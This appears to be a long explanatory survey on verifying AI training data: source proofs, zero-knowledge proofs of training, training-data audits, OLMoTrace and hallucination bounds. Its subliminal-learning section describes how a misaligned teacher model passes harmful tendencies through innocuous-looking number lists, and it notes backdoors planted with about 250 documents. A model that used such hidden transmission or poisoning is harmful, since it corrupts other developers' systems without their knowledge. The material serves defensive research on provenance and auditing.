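
Town Crier runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to read or change. Alice encrypts her login details and sends them there. A program in the environment logs in as her, fetches the record over TLS and outputs either the record or a fact drawn from it. The processor adds an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran. Anyone relying on the attestation has to trust the chip's maker and design. Allen and colleagues describe a processor flaw, the ÆPIC Leak, that let attackers extract secrets and forge attestations using software alone.

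Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019), in *DECO*, avoid special hardware by splitting the key between Alice and a verifier, which could be the company:

1. Alice and the verifier set up the connection together. The server gets the tag key *k*, Alice gets a share *a*, and the verifier gets a share *v*, where *k* = *a* + *v*. If *k* were 71, Alice might hold 30 and the verifier 41. The hospital sees an ordinary connection.
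2. They jointly compute the tag for Alice's request, and the hospital returns the encrypted record with its own tag.
3. Alice sends the encrypted reply to the verifier, which commits her to that version.
4. The verifier reveals its share. Alice can now compute *k* and check the reply, but she can no longer replace it.
5. Alice reveals parts of the record or proves facts about it.

In a test over a long-distance network, the joint setup took 2.85 seconds and the request 2.52 seconds. The proofs for three sample applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

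Only people who trust the verifier have reason to believe the result. If the company were the verifier and colluded with Alice, they could combine their shares and forge any record. A regulator would therefore want an independent verifier. Chainlink now includes both systems in a commercial product. Ari Juels, the survey editor from Chainlink, also helped design DECO.

### A wrong diagnosis with a valid proof

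Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server and treat its reply as "the ground truth". DECO proves only that the hospital's website returned this record in answer to this request. If a doctor entered type 1 diabetes for a patient with type 2, the wrong diagnosis passes through unchanged. This is the same oracle problem as with the Paris thermometer.

DECO also lets Alice hide parts of a page, so she could prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. But she could reveal a diagnosis from March and hide the note from May that withdrew it. The company can limit this by fixing the request in advance and requiring certain fields, such as the full list of diagnoses. It still won't learn about a second hospital that Alice doesn't mention.

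A user might quote a website out of context. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a bank customer with less than $1,000 sends customer service a message containing the text that would show a balance of $5,000. The customer then opens the message on the bank's website and reveals only that text, which really did come from the bank. DECO counters this by making the customer prove where the text appears in the page's structure.

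Protecting patients' privacy can make honest errors harder to find. In the survey's design, the records are readable only inside trusted hardware, so no employee sees them. Software can still flag an impossible blood pressure, but a doctor can't read a strange case and call the hospital about it.

Source proofs should still make poisoning much harder. Someone who wants to plant 250 false records would have to get them into a hospital's own system instead of just writing 250 PDFs. Allen and colleagues expect authenticated sources to limit poisoning, though they list how to measure the benefit as an open question.

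### What a proof of training claims

Once the company has its records, it can make a claim about the model:

M = Train(D, r)

D is the set of records, and r is the random numbers that set the model's starting parameters and the order of the records in training. Train is a fixed procedure that includes the model's design and the number of training steps. The company publishes commitments to D and M, which can be simple hashes, and then proves that the committed data and model satisfy the equation.

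Allen and colleagues suggest training inside trusted hardware, which can attest to which data sources and program were used. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trusting a chip maker, and it lets the company prove to others that the equation holds without revealing the records or the model's parameters.

To produce such a proof, software rewrites the training as a very large set of equations in whole numbers. Many of these are long sums, because neural networks mostly multiply matrices. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, a common method for checking these sums. It checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the company sends a polynomial, and the verifier picks a random point at which to test it.

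A company that lied about the sum would have to send a wrong polynomial in some round. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points. If the verifier picks at random from 2⁶⁴ possible points, the chance of missing the lie in a given round is at most about one in nine quintillion.

The proof is therefore extremely strong evidence that M = Train(D, r), but this equation would still hold if 1% of the diagnoses in D were wrong.

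### How long the proofs take

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves each training step and folds the result into a single proof of the whole run. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, each step took 22 minutes to prove. The final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps it covers.

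*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) had already reported proofs in under a second per step for a network of the same size. That network had a different design, though, and Kaizen's time includes combining the steps.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system that adds an audit after the proof of training. The developer commits to the data and the finished model and proves that training on that data produced the model. Anyone can then propose a question about the committed data or model, and the developer publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct. Proving a training step on one picture took between 47.5 and 328 seconds for the image classifier MobileNet v2, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

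Newer systems handle much larger models by proving only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Xia and colleagues list *VeriLoRA*'s (2025) proving time as 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step takes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, and a laptop can check the proof for a full run in under a fifth of a second.

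| System | What one step covers | Proving time per step | 10,000 steps, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 10 million parameters, 64 examples | under 1 second | under 3 hours |
| Kaizen | 10 million parameters, 16 images | 22 minutes | 153 days |
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, 1 image | 47.5–328 seconds | 5–38 days |
| *VeriLoRA* | 3–13 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 122–249 seconds | 14–29 days |
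| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Fine-tuning only, 2,048 tokens | 16.8–31.2 seconds | 2–4 days |

The last column is calculated from the time per step. The researchers used different hardware, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

Proving that a large model was trained from scratch as claimed is not yet feasible. If the proof took a thousand times as long as the training, a one-month run would need about 83 years of proving on the same hardware. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can therefore prove the fine-tuning but not the earlier training. Its proof would be valid even if the original model had a backdoor.

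*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this burden by proving how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't prepare the model for it. The developer then proves the model's score. For a 512-token test, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

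The result does not show which data the model learned from, even though the system's name stands for "proof of training". It may still be more useful to a hospital than the full training history, provided the auditor has test cases with reliable diagnoses.

### Records left out or slipped in

A less demanding way to check D is to examine the training history. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as a procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. In the paper's version, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier must keep all of it secret.

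A verifier can check for claimed texts that the developer left out of training, because a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each text, the verifier measures how far the model's error fell between two checkpoints, compared with unseen texts. Suppose the verifier chooses a threshold that 10% of unseen texts score below. If the developer skipped a share κ of the claimed texts, those should score like unseen texts, so at least κ × 10% of the claimed texts should be below the threshold. If only 2% are, κ is at most about 20%.

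This test can't find added texts, because the verifier measures only those the developer declared. To look for additions, the verifier can repeat the training between two checkpoints with the declared data and compare the result with the developer's later checkpoint. This takes a lot of computation, so the verifier can do it only for a few stretches of training. The verifier also has to allow for small differences between computers.

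Choi and colleagues say that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to only a few items. They aim to catch changes to a substantial fraction of the data, while adding as little as 1.3% to the original computation. Such a check would therefore probably miss a backdoor planted with only 250 documents. A complete zero-knowledge proof would catch a single undeclared document, but not a harmful one that the developer included in the committed data.

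None of these methods reveals what the company removed before it committed to the data. Suppose hospital patients supply 100,000 records, and the company drops the 4,000 from patients over 80 because they lower the model's score. It commits to the other 96,000 and trains on exactly those. The proof is valid, and Choi and colleagues' test finds nothing missing, because the model learned from every declared record.

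To catch this, an auditor needs a list that the company doesn't control. An independent verifier could publish commitments to all 100,000 records as they arrive. If every record in D is on that list, none appears twice, and D has 100,000 records, then nothing is missing. If D has only 96,000, the company has to explain the difference. It may have a good reason, such as patients withdrawing their consent. Even the full list leaves out people who never sent a record, so the model may still work badly for them.

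### Why recorded training data are not enough

Allen and colleagues give three reasons why recording a model's training data on a blockchain doesn't make the model trustworthy:

- A record of the data is not proof that the developer used them.
- The training procedure and the computing environment also affect how a model behaves.
- Training involves so much randomness that checking a model against its recorded history is infeasible "even in principle".

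*Distributed Ledger for Provenance Tracking of Artificial Intelligence Assets* (Lüthi, Gagnaux and Gygli, 2020) describes a system for medical and other AI projects in which a developer registers a model by submitting its hash, a web address, a description and a list of "parents", such as the training dataset. The smart contract stores what it receives, so a company could train a model on posts from a health forum and list a hospital dataset as its parent. A proof of training would expose the false entry, because its equation would not hold for the hospital data.

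A proof of training also specifies the procedure, which partly answers the second objection. But knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to know how it will perform on the next patient. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested their method, ZkAudit, on a model that sorts skin pictures into 23 diseases. The model was right 38.5% of the time, and a proof that the developer followed that procedure would be just as valid if it had been right 95% of the time. They acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against data poisoning.

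#### Can someone repeat the training exactly?

The survey's claim about randomness is too strong, because a developer can record the random numbers r and use them again. Rounding is a harder problem, because different graphics processors add numbers in different orders, and the order can change the rounded result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Over millions of calculations, such differences lead to different models.

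*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a method that kept hardware differences from causing mismatches between the developer's and auditor's results for two fairly small models. Both calculate with extra digits and then round. This usually gives them the same number, but sometimes their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2 and 2.5001 rounds to 3. In close cases, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

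This method produced identical results on three types of graphics processor when training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million). If an auditor's result differs from the developer's, they can compare hashes of their checkpoints to find where the two training runs diverged. With 1,024 checkpoints, a search that halves the range each time takes about ten comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only one short stretch of training.

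Allen and colleagues describe this work elsewhere in their survey, along with software that fixes the order of the additions. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem by using whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine. In ZkAudit's three image tests, this lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The survey's objection applies to an ordinary training run whose developer didn't prepare for an exact replay, but this is a practical limit that developers can plan for.

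#### Who chooses the random numbers

Even if anyone can repeat the training, the developer may have picked the random numbers used in it to get a result it wanted. A company could train 100 models, each with different random numbers, and publish the one that most often recommends its own drug. It could then give a valid proof of how that model was trained without mentioning the other 99.

Choi and colleagues have the developer commit to the random numbers in advance, and ZkAudit can take the order of the data from a public source of randomness. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that the finished model is close to the best one for its data. This leaves the developer less room to choose, but the best model for false data can still be wrong.

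### Licences, consent and swapped models

Proofs of training work best for questions about the data or the calculation. For example, a photographer may want to know whether a company trained on a particular picture without a licence. In a test on 1,020 flower pictures, ZkAudit could prove that every training image differed from a copyright holder's image under a chosen measure of similarity. This cost $108, or about ten cents per picture. The answer is only as reliable as the similarity measure, and it doesn't cover pictures already used to train an earlier model.

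Patients could use the same method to enforce consent. If Alice withdraws her permission, the company can train a new model and prove that her record isn't in the new dataset. It should search for her other records too, since a copy from a second hospital would have a different hash. If the company trains in trusted hardware, Alice can also check an attestation before she sends her record to confirm that the program will delete it after training.

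An auditor can ask about any property that a program can compute, such as how many of the patients were women. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that demographic audits cost about the same as the copyright audit. Someone still has to decide which property matters, and the audit's result depends on the information in each patient's record.

A hospital that has tested and approved a model also needs to know that the company hasn't replaced it with a cheaper one. The company can commit to the approved model and attach to each answer a proof that this model produced it. Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system, zkLLM, takes nearly 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. They also list a vendor's system that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, about 20 times zkLLM's rate.

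Another check takes much less computation and adds only milliseconds. The company commits to the model's intermediate calculations for each answer, and the hospital's software checks a random path through them. According to Allen and colleagues, this gives strong protection against a company that runs a different model, but not yet against one that fabricates the intermediate calculations.

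## Harmless-looking data from a model with hidden traits

Developers often train a new model, called the student, on text written by an existing one, called the teacher. Experiments since 2025 have found that a teacher can pass on a preference, or a tendency to give harmful answers, through text that seems unrelated to either. Someone who reads every item may find nothing wrong, so a developer may need a record of which model wrote the text to recognize the risk.

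### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which the journal *Nature* published in April 2026. Their best-known experiment works as follows:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, telling it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of short lists of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, an owl-loving teacher continues 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with 654, 823, 571.
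3. The researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never gets the owl prompt.

When the researchers used GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on the output of a teacher with no favourite, named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. This shows that the preference does not come from training on lists of numbers in general. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

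In another experiment, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The researchers also removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still picked up the tendency. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from the student's advice to someone fed up with their husband. Such examples show how bad the answers could be but don't measure how often they occurred.

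Other teams have repeated the number experiment with models that anyone can download. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained each student on 10,000 lists and asked it 50 questions 100 times each. They usually repeated the experiment with six separately generated datasets. The effect appeared in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

### Why the student follows the teacher

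Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same parameters as its teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, reduce its core to one formula:

student's first step ∝ JᵀJΔ

Δ is the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. J describes how the model's output on the training task, such as continuing lists, responds to a small change in each parameter. JΔ therefore approximates how much the trait changed the teacher's lists. Multiplying by Jᵀ gives the parameter change that reduces this difference fastest. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

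The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's change is ΔᵀJᵀJΔ, which is the squared length of JΔ and so can't be negative. Unless the trait left the lists unchanged, the student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction. If the teacher acquired its preference for owls in one small training step, a small enough step by the student also makes the student more likely to name owls, even though it trained only on numbers.

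Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Each model's output on lists is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 1, so its output on lists also rises to 1. The student has to raise its own a + b to match that output. The fastest way is to raise both parameters equally, so a small step might take each to 0.1. The student's preference for owls is then also 0.1.

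A student from a different starting model might produce its lists with a + c, where c has nothing to do with owls. It can match the same lists by raising a and c, leaving b at 0.

#### From one step to many

The theorem covers only one small step near the shared starting point, but real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested what happens over a full training run, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. They trained the teacher on the digits, and trained the student only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

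Over 100 runs, the student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. In 78% of the training steps, copying the extra outputs also pushed the student slightly towards recognising digits. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs about as well as before. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism caused the transfer in this network, but a language model is far more complicated.

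The theorem also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's parameters. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on their finding that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal calculations. A student trained on the teacher's output learns to add a similar vector. When the researchers cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

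This also helps explain why some preferences don't transfer. Adding the vector for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs directly to Qwen did not make it name that animal, and students did not learn those preferences from lists either.

#### Where the preference is in the data

Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposed an early explanation, that some words and numbers are "entangled", so making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write certain numbers. Blank and colleagues point out that later researchers still got the effect after excluding the entangled numbers from training.

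Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the frequency of each number was enough to pass on a teacher's preference. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then replaced all the numbers in a new set of lists with random draws at the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, students trained on these lists acquired 40% to 92% of the preference that the original lists produced. In OLMo models they acquired only 5% to 36%, so much of the effect there probably depends on the order of the numbers or on the prompts used to generate them.

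When number frequencies are enough to pass on a hidden trait, no individual list is at fault. A reviewer could approve all 10,000 lists one at a time and still miss that some numbers appear slightly too often across the dataset.

### Disputes about when it happens

Feng and colleagues showed that a teacher model's preference can transfer to a student even when the whole student model is trained, though this takes more data than LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a fully trained student named cats 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest LoRA adapter did so 87% of the time. When the researchers supplied far more lists, full training transferred the preference too. Nief and colleagues were therefore wrong to call the effect an artifact of LoRA, which they did because it disappeared when they trained the whole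 model. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with full training in a small model, using a plain training algorithm that Blank and colleagues had thought couldn't produce it.

Feng and colleagues found that students picked up more of the teacher's hidden traits when penalties kept them close to their starting point. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, a penalty that earlier researchers had found helpful in small language models lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

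Whether anyone notices the trait can depend on how they test the student. Nief and colleagues trained a student on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favoured animal when asked for a story or other everyday text.

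*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in models that process pictures as well as text. Its strength varied by animal and model, and was greatest for pandas. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues connected a student model trained on number lists to an image generator, which then drew the student's preferred animal more often.

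### Transfer between different models

In the original study, lists from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen 2.5, according to a passage quoted in the slides *Subliminal Effects* (2026). Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students to look for weaker effects. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

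| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise in the animal's probability among affected students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared starting model, but it is usually much weaker. The last column leaves out unaffected students, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller than the column shows. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it harmed the students' general language ability.

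The starting model matters less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of from finished text. With this method, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The probabilities cover animal names even when no animal appears in the text. When they excluded animal names from one such test between two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing transferred.

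Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one family of models to another. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using normal-looking text to pass on positive feelings about Catholicism, the UK and Stalin. But Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of the preference in such text, so careful reading may help somewhat.

### What to record about generated data

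A check for truth can't catch a preference hidden in lists of numbers, because "654, 823, 571" is neither true nor false. Code can be right or wrong, but even a working program could come from a misaligned teacher. Unlike a planted document with a trigger, such data may contain no suspicious item to remove. A developer who knows which model produced the data can test that model instead of the data, or choose a student with a different starting model. But Kitkana and Arora note that this kind of training often works better when the student starts from the teacher.

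The record for a generated dataset should include the system prompt, the exact version of the model and any fine-tuning, because the model's name isn't enough to tell apart datasets that affect students differently. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the cat-loving teacher and the neutral one were the same model with different system prompts. The label "generated by Qwen 2.5" would be correct for both datasets, though only one makes students prefer cats.

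It should also list models that influenced the data without writing them:

- **Graders.** When Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's probabilities, the students wrote the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. A record of authorship alone would omit the teacher.
- **Selectors.** Feng and colleagues describe a method that passes on a preference by using a biased model to choose examples from an existing dataset.
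- **Earlier authors.** *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that hidden traits can survive a faithful paraphrase, so a record that names only the model that did the paraphrasing could miss the source of the trait.

Even this list is incomplete. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment using random numbers that no model had written. Long and Paulo calculated which numbers would make a student model more likely to name a chosen animal as its favourite, then left some of the other numbers out of its training. This changed which animal the student named. A record could correctly list a random number generator as the source, so it also needs to include which numbers the developer trained on and how they chose them.

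#### When the teacher's traits are unknown

A complete record still doesn't reveal the teacher's traits. Someone has to test the teacher to find them, and the wolf experiment shows how easily a test with the wrong prompt could miss one. Measuring a teacher's preference also doesn't reliably predict what a student will learn. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at either the beginning or the end. The teachers ended up about equally biased, but those whose documents stated it first passed on much less of that bias. The researchers conclude that developers need to examine the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour. If the teacher was itself trained on another model's output, the same applies to that model.

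A data supplier may also lie about the teacher model. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the original study for *Nature*, told Live Science that someone could give a model a malicious goal, use it to write helpful training data, and publish the data for others to use. A signature would identify the publisher, but the publisher could leave the malicious fine-tuning out of the record. Proof that a particular model wrote the data would show whether the publisher had lied about which model it was, but not what the model's goal was. Hollinsworth considers accidents more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies, where an honest record is most useful.

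If a company later discovers that a teacher model was misaligned, it can use the record to find the datasets that teacher generated and the students trained on them, as it would with planted documents. The record matters even more here because the company may not be able to identify those datasets by reading them.

Researchers are also looking for ways to detect hidden traits without a record. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the training signal from some of these datasets correlates with the teacher's steering vector, which might eventually help auditors check data before training. Amjith and colleagues can already identify the trait of nearly every student in their experiments from its parameters alone. Those students had simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, but a tendency to give harmful advice may be harder to recognise.

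## False answers from models trained on fully recorded data

Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI publishes all the training data for its OLMo language models. Anyone can check whether phrases in an OLMo answer appear in that data, but an answer can be false even if all of its phrases appear there.

### How OLMoTrace matches an answer to training text

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that searches the data in seconds. For the OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters, it covers 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. It processes each answer in five steps:

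1. It finds the passages that also occur word for word in the training data. A passage can't run past the end of a sentence, and the tool ignores any match that lies inside a longer one.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To measure distinctiveness, it multiplies the frequencies of a passage's tokens, so long passages with rare words rank highest.
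3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It merges overlapping passages into a single highlight.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words fit the question and answer.

Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index built in advance, which lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given point in the answer, the tool looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in this list. The longest match is always at one of the two neighbouring entries. A lookup takes about 40 steps because each step halves the part of the list still to search. Answers averaged 458 tokens, and a search took 4.46 seconds on average.

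In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data. A reader could open a matching document, see which website it came from and judge whether to trust it.

Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the matching documents as the cause of an answer, evidence for it or citations. An AI grader judged only 63.3% of the top-ranked documents relevant. The rest were off topic, too general or not informative enough.

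A missing match doesn't prove that the model invented something either, because the model may have reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that changing the names in a piece of code was enough to stop OLMoTrace from reliably ranking the true source first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the same kind of matching to OLMo's answers about moral dilemmas and found 86% of the matching text in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. Decisions are probably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the gap, but the decision is the part a user would act on.

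### A false sentence made from two true ones

Suppose the training data contain two true sentences about a county's bridges:

- "Ruth Calloway designed Mill Bridge, which opened to traffic in 1933."
- "Floods delayed Ferry Bridge, which opened to traffic in 1951."

A model trained on sentences about Mill Bridge and Ferry Bridge writes, "Ruth Calloway designed Mill Bridge, which opened to traffic in 1951." This is false, but all of its parts come from the data. The words up to "in" match the sentence about Mill Bridge, and the words "Bridge, which opened to traffic in 1951" match the sentence about Ferry Bridge.

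The two matches overlap. If OLMoTrace kept both, it would merge them and highlight the whole sentence. A reader could easily conclude that the sentence itself was in the training data, although no document contains it. Opening the two documents would reveal the mistake.

Both documents would have valid hashes and signatures, and this time both would also be true, since the error arose only when the model combined them.

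### Why error-free data still lead to errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations, which they define as plausible false statements, are to be expected even if everything in the training data is true. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

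Their proof concerns base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training. It compares writing true statements with distinguishing them from false ones.

#### From classifying to writing

Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training data and half are plausible false ones picked at random. The language model can serve as the classifier. If E is the number of plausible false statements, the test accepts a statement as true whenever the model would write it with a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

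share of false output ≥ 2 × share of test statements misjudged − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements. V/E is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. For the model, δ is the difference between how often it writes the accepted statements and how often they occur in the data.

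The formula follows from the two mistakes the test can make:

- If it accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it.
- If it rejects a true statement, the model writes that statement too rarely. A calibrated model doesn't move the missing probability to the accepted statements, so it has to stay among the rejected ones. The true statements there can hold at most 1/E each, or V/E in total. The rest goes to false statements.

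The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test. If the model misjudges 10% of the test statements and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of what it writes is false.

#### Birthdays that appear only once

A model can only guess some facts if they are missing from its training data. A person's name and job don't reveal their birthday, so a model that has never seen the date will guess wrong 364 times out of 365.

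The data can be used to estimate how often this will happen. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are the only mention of that person's birthday. If someone removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus didn't give that person's birthday. By similar reasoning, which goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, about 20% of new questions from the same source will concern someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

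The model may still remember every birthday that appeared once in its training data. The number of these birthdays is a good estimate of how many others are missing from that data.

The exact bound has corrections. With at least 99% probability,

share of wrong answers ≥ share appearing once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of statements in the training data. For a calibrated model and a 20% share, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million statements, but only about 8% with one million. The researchers also prove that a calibrated model can get by with an error rate close to the share appearing once, so the bound can't be much higher.

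#### What the bound assumes

The theorem requires several conditions that real models don't fully meet:

- All the training data are true.
- The right answers follow no pattern.
- Users' questions resemble those in the training data.
- There is only one way to write each fact.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data contain falsehoods or state facts in several ways. The theorem is limited more by its assumption that the facts follow no learnable pattern. The bound doesn't apply to arithmetic, for example, because a model can learn to add two numbers it has never seen together.

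Models can also make errors when no fact is missing. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. A related model that spelled out the word letter by letter counted correctly. Better records of the training data would not have prevented this mistake, because the question contained all the information needed to answer it.

Calibration is the assumption most likely to fail in a finished chatbot. Pretraining rewards calibration, but later training can undo it, as happened with GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

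Kalai and Santosh Vempala published an earlier bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) points out that this bound depends on assumptions about the data as well as on calibration. *Innovation* (2026) shows that one form of it guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough, unless there is a further assumption about how likely the different facts are. The 2025 version avoids that weakness because its correction for corpus size shrinks as the corpus grows, but it still applies only to facts without a pattern.

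### Why chatbots guess

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it isn't very useful.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that chatbots guess because developers train them to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so even a random guess at someone's birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than admitting uncertainty.

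The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" earns zero, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. At 95% confidence, an answer earns an average of 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 points, and at 80% it loses 1. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the benchmarks rather than its own training choices, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

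Letting a chatbot search the web helps with facts missing from its training data, but it doesn't remove the reward for guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

### How often news answers are wrong

A chatbot that searches the web can link to its sources, which should make mistakes easier to find. The largest test of such answers by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of the answers and accuracy in 20%.

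| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. The other three assistants average about 18%. Accuracy varied much less among the assistants, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

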